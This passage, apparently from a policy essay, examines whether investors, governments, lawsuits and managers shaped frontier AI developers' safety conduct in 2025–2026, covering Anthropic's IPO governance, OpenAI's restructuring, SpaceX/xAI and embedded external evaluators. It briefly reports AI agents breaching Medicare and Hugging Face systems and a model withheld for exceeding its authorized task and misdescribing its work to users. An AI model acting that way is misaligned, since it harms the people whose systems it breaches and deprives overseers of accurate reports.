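Amazon and Google might have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic could ask Google for $20 billion of further financing under certain conditions, but Google halved that amount by buying about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers also set out when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Nicholas Zinner points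 out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

To use this route, investors would have to get a resolution onto Amazon's ballot, win enough votes to worry its board, and persuade the board to risk a very valuable business relationship. Anthropic would then have to give in. Even the first step is difficult, given Amazon's success in excluding resolutions in 2026. At Alphabet, the founders would defeat any resolution they disliked. Google also competes with Anthropic, so a demand from Google that Anthropic release models more slowly might look like an attempt to weaken a rival.

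Amazon has strong financial reasons to keep Anthropic growing. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A serious accident would hurt that investment, so Amazon also has some interest in safety. But a long delay would hurt it too, and Amazon's shareholders would notice losses from a delay more easily than the benefit of avoiding an accident.

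A more modest approach seems more realistic. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so Amazon's shareholders could ask what safety evidence the company requires before it offers a new model there. They wouldn't need a vote at Anthropic, because the question is about Amazon's conduct. If Amazon started asking for an outside evaluation, every developer that wanted to sell through it would have a reason to get one.

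### Protection from whom?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that this structure protects safety from people who only want profit. If an ordinary company held back a profitable model for six months, a hedge fund could try to replace its directors, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon. At Anthropic, the fund couldn't win a board seat without the founders' support. In the letter that accompanied the prospectus, the founders reserved the right to move more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

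The founders' finances partly support this reading. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and can do so without losing control. At the offer price, that would reduce a founder's holding from about $20 billion to $4 billion. Each would still have a large financial stake, but would lose less when the company spends money on precautions.

Critics can reply that the same structure protects management from everyone, including people who want it to be more careful. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the extra votes as a way to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, and they work equally well against religious investors and hedge funds. The Trust is supposed to check management, but it picks its own members, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule it. Vonk thinks that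 leaves oversight mainly to governments.

Other companies' experience with such guardians is discouraging. Fortune (2026) discusses a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on arrangements that let guardians of a company's mission override its investors. Fortune counts only three companies that have tried them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's ended up in a bitter public fight with its parent company, Unilever. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Three cases can't establish much, but the first two suggest that a guardian's legal authority may not survive a serious conflict with the people who run or fund the company.

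Both sides are right about who holds the votes, and mainly disagree about whether the founders will use them well. The founders' best example of restraint is a model that Anthropic initially kept from wide release because of its hacking abilities. But they did this before they had the Class F share, so they evidently didn't need 50.1% of the votes. They might answer that shareholders in a listed company are less patient. It is too soon to tell, since the training delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 came less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

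Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic now reports results every quarter, so outsiders will be able to see when it has a bad quarter and whether it still holds models back. They would learn even more if the Trust's directors stopped a release the founders wanted, but there is no public record of that happening.

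## OpenAI and other developers: leverage over private and formerly capped-profit companies

OpenAI is the only one of the seven main developers whose shares don't trade on a stock market, so a church fund can't file a shareholder proposal there under Rule 14a-8 or sell OpenAI stock in protest. Outsiders have still changed how OpenAI works. Two state attorneys general won the main safety terms, while the investors with real bargaining power mostly got better financial terms.

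### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the subsidiary bought a share of its profits up to a fixed limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

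The structure's terms gave investors almost no influence. They signed an agreement that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment more or less as a donation. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

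OpenAI designed these rules to stop investors from putting profit first, but the rules also gave no say to investors who worried about safety, because the nonprofit's board controlled the company.

### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat and heard the news only minutes before the public.

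Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

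The board could legally have refused, but it would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, continued the work with the same people. Investors with no votes therefore helped overturn a board's most important decision in less than a week.

The investors' contribution is hard to separate from the staff's. The staff probably mattered more, since OpenAI could have looked for another investor but couldn't have replaced 700 AI specialists. But Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable by giving them somewhere to go together. This supports Broccardo and colleagues' suggestion that a worker boycott can be powerful where skilled people are scarce.

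An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, though the episode is often told as a victory of profit over safety. Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI's investors would do if the board stopped a dangerous model. Values-driven investors are also unlikely to have Microsoft's influence, because Microsoft could offer computing power and jobs, and it wanted what most of the staff wanted. Many employees would probably oppose an investor who asked for a long delay, because the delay could reduce the value of the employees' equity.

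### What the attorneys general won

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* reports that the crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure. In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge OpenAI's restructuring without owning shares. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, and each state's attorney general can go to court to protect such assets. Delaware's attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI dropped its first plan after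 prompting from Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. That is Jennings's own office's account, but OpenAI also mentions nearly a year of talks with both offices.

The final version took effect in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no limit on profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

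Those percentages have probably fallen, because OpenAI has since sold a lot of new stock. A spreadsheet that circulated in April 2026, described in Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain*, lists Microsoft at 26.79% and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at 11.66%. The Microsoft figure looks too high, because OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have cut a 27% stake to about 23% unless Microsoft bought more.

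The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
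- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all its board meetings. A second Foundation director must also stay off that board within a year.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its power to appoint directors. His office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

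The first condition is stricter than the law that applies to Anthropic, whose directors have to balance the public's interests against shareholders'. Jennings also got OpenAI Group to follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out in its *November update* that the earlier plan would have dropped this promise by default. The promise is one of the few commitments at any developer that deals directly with competition from rivals, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would keep it.

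The investors had leverage too, and they used it for other things.

| Who | Source of leverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Could challenge the restructuring in court | The Foundation kept control, with the safety conditions above |
| Microsoft | Existing contracts and a large investment | About 27% of the company, access to its models through 2032, and $250 billion of cloud business |
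| SoftBank | $22.5 billion that depended on the restructuring | Ordinary shares with no limit on profits |
| Elon Musk, co-founder and early donor | A lawsuit | A jury sided with OpenAI |

SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank made funding for OpenAI conditional on changes to its legal structure, which shows that an investor with enough money can set such terms. None of these investors appears to have won a safety condition, although their contracts are mostly private.

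### How much the conditions are worth

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit did try to impose its authority in 2023, but the outcome supports Weissman's view more than it undermines it.

The two boards also overlap almost completely. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the deal is better than the earlier proposals but that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation has a similar conflict of interest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which shows that it held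 about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $8 billion on paper, or about 200 times its grants for the year.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. He is only an observer on OpenAI Group's board. He seems to be the second separate director that the attorneys general required, though they didn't require that director to be a safety researcher.

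Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, but its safety chief, not the committee, gave the public explanation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the committee's veto affects decisions.

The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, and the California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. A company's promise to a shareholder rarely has either protection.

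### Ways into a private company

A private developer's investors have the most power just before they invest. They can ask for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or the right to pay in installments that depend on what the company does. SoftBank used its money to get a restructuring, and an investor could use the same method for safety, for instance by releasing each installment only after a named evaluator has tested the latest model. But the developer will prefer money without conditions, so the investor has to be very large or offer a better price.

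Large investors in private companies usually negotiate information rights too, which typically cover accounts and budgets. They could also ask for safety test results and incident reports, which would take little extra work because the company already has these documents. However, the investor would normally have to keep them confidential, so the public could not check whether sharing them had any effect.

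Most values-driven investors can't buy directly into a developer's funding round, but some invest in venture capital funds that do. Universities, foundations and pension funds usually commit money to a venture fund for about ten years, and the fund's managers choose the companies. Before signing, these investors can negotiate a side letter that limits what the fund buys or requires its managers to ask about safety. Afterward, their main threat is to stay out of the managers' next fund.

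That threat is weak when a firm is popular, and the university holds OpenAI only indirectly. Suppose a university puts $50 million into a $5 billion fund, which invests a tenth of its money in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The fund would own 0.04% of OpenAI, and the university's indirect stake would be 0.0004%, worth $5 million. Students and churches could still embarrass a famous university over its venture investments, as they did over South Africa, but they would first have to find out what the funds own, which venture firms often keep private.

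Lenders offer a less obvious route to influence. According to Particle.news, SoftBank paid for part of its OpenAI stake with a bridge loan arranged by JPMorgan and other banks. A lender earns only interest if OpenAI thrives but can lose the whole loan if SoftBank fails, so it has more reason than a shareholder to dislike large gambles. JPMorgan is also a listed company without a controlling founder, and religious investors have plenty of experience with shareholder resolutions at banks. However, a bridge loan lasts a year or two, and the bank cares about being repaid, which might happen long before any disaster.

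Microsoft is probably the most practical route for investors who want to influence OpenAI. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and its outside shareholders could win a vote. As at Amazon, they could ask what safety evidence the company requires before it sells a new model to cloud customers. But Microsoft may not want to press OpenAI very hard. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such stakes as hedges on the big companies' own AI work, and Microsoft's stake is worth more if OpenAI grows. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power in the restructuring, so OpenAI can more easily turn to other suppliers.

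### Investors who came for safety

Anthropic's early backers are the closest example of what values-driven investors can do at a private developer. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led the company's first big funding round in 2021. He has spent much of his fortune on reducing the risk of human extinction, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety research, also invested.

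That round raised $124 million, and Anthropic's public offering raised about 750 times as much, so Tallinn's investment should have given him far more influence than a pension fund's can now. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter, which he signed, asking every developer to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But no major developer, including Anthropic, announced a pause.

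That November, while OpenAI's future was still unsettled after Altman's dismissal, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance schemes were, and that the world shouldn't rely on them. His remark was striking because Anthropic had just set up such a scheme, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Tallinn may have influenced Anthropic in ways outsiders can't see, but its founders already cared about safety, so it would be hard to tell what they did because of him. Early investors like him may have helped most by accepting arrangements, such as the Trust, that ordinary investors might have resisted.

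Their shares can also pass to investors with different priorities. Sam Bankman-Fried, who described AI safety as one of his main concerns, put about $500 million from his cryptocurrency businesses into Anthropic in 2022. The businesses collapsed that year, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. The buyers included Jane Street, a trading firm that by November 2026 was on course to make $35 billion from its shares.

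### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, and the press didn't notice for more than a year. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* puts Musk's share of the equity after the public offering at 42.5%, about half his share of the votes. His extra votes do not expire, according to National Law Review.

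Sen, Kerber and McGee report that nobody but Musk can fire him. They also found that the company's filing includes stricter rules on shareholder proposals. Bruce Herbert, who runs an ethical investment firm in Seattle, told them the terms close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously."

SpaceX shareholders face two barriers to suing. First, SpaceX sends many shareholder claims to arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury, and bars shareholders from bringing class actions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). Few investors with $25,000 of stock would pay for a case of their own. Second, Texas lets a company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they can sue its directors on its behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX sought, 3% is over $52 billion, whereas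 Anthropic shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue over public benefit.

Musk's pay doesn't encourage caution either. One of his stock awards depends on the company's market value and on 100 terawatts of data centers in space, and another requires a colony of a million people on Mars.

On May 13, 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California public employees' pension fund called SpaceX's terms "novel and extreme," according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). The New York City comptroller's office had led the campaign after which polluters cut their toxic releases, but this time it got no visible concession. SpaceX went public a month later with Musk's votes and the arbitration terms intact, and raised $85 billion.

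### OpenAI before its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company," Verdict reported. Later that month, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for a different reason, "everything happening with safety," according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business."

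Garfinkle (2026) takes the safety fears seriously in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, but wonders whether they are easier to talk about than present concerns. Reports of a delay came before the safety alarm in September, which gives that suspicion some support. But in November private investors bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI had passed its reported target and still didn't list, so valuation can't fully explain the delay. The company now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

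Investors may have the most leverage in the months before the listing, when the company is still settling its terms and wants large funds to commit to buying. US law also makes a company liable for important false statements in its registration statement, so a promise about outside testing would carry more legal risk there than in a blog post. After the listing, many funds will buy the shares almost automatically. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most institutional investors will effectively index the big AI companies, which would make a threat not to buy hard to believe.

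Investor pressure has a poor record so far. The comptrollers' letter didn't change SpaceX's terms, and SOC Investment Group's letters didn't delay Anthropic's offering. OpenAI might be easier to influence because it has already had to cut a fundraising target. Investors would still do better to ask for a small concession. OpenAI had to show California's attorney general the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and investors could ask it to publish that contract. Or they could ask it to promise not to copy SpaceX's limits on lawsuits.

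If OpenAI listed its shares, investors would lose some leverage and gain some. The stake needed to sue over public benefit would fall from 2% of the company, or $25 billion at November's valuation, to $2 million, the same as at Anthropic. Shareholders could also file resolutions if Rule 14a-8 survives, but the Foundation would still choose every director.

Investors may have more success if they write to the attorneys general. California's office can raise investors' concerns with OpenAI's senior staff every quarter, and would get notice if the Foundation planned to give up any control before the listing. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organize earlier public letters urging both attorneys general to block the restructuring. Both allowed it, but Obsolete reports that Hedley saw two "silver linings" in the deal: directors must consider only the mission on safety, and the committee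 can halt a release.

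## Recent changes in safety conduct and what caused them

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release, Anthropic put off training its next one, and both let outside evaluators work inside the company. Values-driven investors played little visible part. Alarming incidents, managers' own beliefs, and pressure from governments and rivals caused most of these changes, but they acted so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

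### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorized task and on how it described its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

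In June, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and in July the company's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the Hugging Face incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

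The US government was also pressing the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Still, the test results are a more convincing reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than a wish to please President Trump. OpenAI's president was due at the White House the day after the company shelved the model, but the training pause had already given OpenAI something to show Trump. The release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November also supports this explanation. The decision probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

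None of the investor campaigns described so far asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and nobody could have filed a resolution there.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access." He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies were still private, so they had no public shareholders to satisfy.

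The idea seems to have come from the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using it internally. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, had made a similar argument in January 2025. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, but they had explained the problem long before the companies acted.

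Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work. It mentions Amodei's promise and the White House accord that companies signed two weeks earlier. Since the promise came first, the accord can't be the original cause of the change at Anthropic, though it may have made the promise harder to drop.

METR's access has already produced a public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how they depended on the redacted evidence.

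*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but weaker reasons to oppose its access, since a critic who can publish is more useful to the public than no critic.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of building its next model. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

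The training delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on that post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

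Management's beliefs are the best explanation here. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September in which Amodei called for slower development. He had therefore taken this position before the company had public shareholders. He also had the power to act on it. According to Sharma, Anthropic's safety framework lets the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

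Outsiders still have to take Amodei's word for his reasons, and a company that has just sold shares would naturally rather describe a delay as a choice than as a response to trouble. The six-week delay may also matter less than it sounds. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who want a much longer slowdown and an international agreement, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Even so, Amodei notes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would risk half of it.

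Amodei thinks good practices spread partly through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but he doesn't mention investors in this account. This account is flattering to Anthropic, but it fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff who threatened to leave helped reverse the board's decision.

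### Laws and a presidential deadline

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

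Most leading developers already had safety frameworks, so the law mainly made it illegal to ignore them. Its deadline for incident reports probably changed conduct more, but outsiders can't easily check because the reports go to a state office that publishes only summaries.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. The advocacy groups that sponsored the new bill weren't investors. Anthropic endorsed it, so if the company obeys the law, both the law and its managers' beliefs may explain its conduct. Amodei now wants federal legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI.

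The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

OpenAI's August statement about pacing came 16 days after the Commission gained these powers. The timing could be a coincidence, since the Hugging Face incident was also recent and OpenAI cited it. But companies usually attribute their caution to principles or test results and seldom to fear of a fine, so OpenAI's failure to mention the powers is weak evidence that they had no influence. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

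The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is voluntary, but Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Meta and SpaceX will be good tests of the accord because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can outvote their companies' other shareholders. If the two companies meet the deadline, the president's request is a much more likely reason than shareholder pressure.

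Governments also buy AI, and they don't always want more restraint. When Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### Teenagers and lawsuits

The link between outside pressure and changes in safety conduct is clearest in protections for teenage users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within about a week the company said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them before the end of September. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, faced similar suits from families, and in November it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots.

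At the same time, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, wrote to the company about child safety, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots. OpenAI may have been working on parental controls before the Raines sued, but the lawsuit and its publicity very likely made the company move faster. By comparison, the group engagements that Dimson and colleagues studied took about two years on average.

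OpenAI has kept adding protections, and its *Safety* news page lists new ones for teenagers on October 30, 2026. CBIS deserves some credit for pressing technology companies on child safety since 2017, but that doesn't make investors a major cause of what OpenAI did eight years later.

### Promises that shrank

OpenAI's evaluator program also looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

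The terms of OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team's access is limited, but it can tell the public what the limits are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

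Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but thinks OpenAI is backing away from its original promise. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord may have helped OpenAI do less by giving it an easier standard to meet. The program might still grow into what Altman described.

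OpenAI's investors had no visible reaction, and private buyers bought more of its shares that month.

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish even a short report. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Alphabet's shareholders could have filed a resolution for 2026 requesting test results before each launch, but the AI resolutions that ICCR's members filed there were about board oversight and misinformation.

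These investors notice when companies back away from commitments on subjects the investors already follow. They noticed when Alphabet removed human rights duties from its audit committee, but did not give late safety reports the same attention.

### Comparing the causes

| Cause | What it best explains | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Duties to follow safety frameworks and report incidents | Strong for what the law requires, weak for anything extra |
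| Litigation | Faster protections for teenagers | Strong on timing, though regulators were pressing too |
| Government requests and customers | Auditors and safety teams under the accord | Fairly strong; the Pentagon has also opposed limits on use |
| Employees and recruits | Researchers' objections to GPT-6.1 Astra | Moderate, because outsiders can't see the internal debate |
| Management's own beliefs | Anthropic's training delay and its promise to admit evaluators | Fairly strong, but it relies on management's own account |
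| Investors | None of the main changes; perhaps some early pressure on child safety | Weak |

The table has no row for incidents because they affect safety conduct through the people already listed in it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, gave researchers reason to object, managers reason to listen, and officials reason to call.

### How to tell whether investors mattered

When several pressures coincide, there may be no single cause. The researchers' objections and the White House's concern might each have been enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case removing either one would have changed nothing. A more useful question is whether, without the investors, the company would have acted later, on weaker terms, or not at all. For example, an investor might have no effect on whether a developer hires an evaluator but still be the reason the evaluator is allowed to publish.

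The timing of a safety change is easy to establish but can mislead about its cause. Anthropic announced its training delay 20 days after SOC Investment Group's letter to prospective investors, so SOC could try to claim some credit. But SOC had asked Anthropic to delay selling shares, not training a model, and Amodei had been calling for slower development since September.

Even when a company does exactly what it was asked to do, the request may not be the cause. A few weeks after the LessWrong writer loops urged Anthropic to publish its trust agreement, the company filed it along with its prospectus. (According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.) The request may have helped, but companies have to file many of their governing documents before they go public, so Anthropic might well have published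 the agreement anyway.

Distinctive wording is better evidence of investor influence than timing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially sees a 5% chance that investors influenced a policy change, which is odds of 1 to 19. The company acts within two months of receiving their letter. If that is twice as likely when investors mattered as when they didn't, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%. The new policy also includes an unusual detail from the letter, such as an evaluator's right to publish after exactly 45 days. If that match is 20 times as likely when investors mattered, the odds rise to 40 to 19, or about 68%.

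Shared wording is evidence that investors influenced a company's policy only if the wording originated in their request. If a church fund files a resolution in 2027 asking Microsoft for "employee-like access", it will be borrowing Amodei's phrase, so finding the phrase in Microsoft's policy would not show that the fund had any influence. Investors who want credit for a change should publish dated requests with specific terms, much as Heeb and Kölbel registered their study before sending any letters.

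Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially emails or board papers written before the decision. Outsiders rarely see them. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much. Lawsuits sometimes make documents public, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did. Even if a memo mentions investors, an executive who already wanted more testing might have cited a shareholder letter to win an argument with the sales department. That would count as influence, though less than the investor might claim.

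Comparing companies can help when documents aren't available. If Microsoft and Amazon faced the same laws and incidents, but only Microsoft faced a serious investor campaign for outside testing and only Microsoft agreed to it, investors would have a good claim to have caused the change. The changes of 2026 don't seem to fit that pattern, because Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators before either had public shareholders. Both were considering going public and may have wanted to reassure future shareholders, but those would have been mostly ordinary funds rather than values-driven investors.

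### The case for indirect influence

Investors' defenders can reply that this method misses indirect influence. Regulators, journalists and employees may later use language from a resolution that failed. The Sullivan Principles similarly supplied language for the 1986 sanctions law, and the sisters' losing resolution on facial recognition may have helped keep attention on the issue until Amazon stopped selling the technology to police.

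Employees might be investors' most promising route to influencing frontier developers. If Amodei is right about recruits, anyone who makes a safety practice well known gives candidates something to ask about in interviews. A resolution that got 5% of the vote but a lot of press coverage could have more effect on hiring than on the board. Religious investors also have an audience that other shareholders lack. Many more people, including some who work at these companies, will hear about the pope's call for independent oversight of AI than will read a proxy statement.

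Indirect influence is real, but claims of it are hard to disprove, so people can use them to defend almost any failed campaign. Real influence should leave some evidence, such as a bill that adopts a shareholder resolution's definition or a staff letter that quotes a resolution. Child safety is the most likely place to find such evidence, because investors had worked on the issue for years before legislators turned their attention to chatbots.

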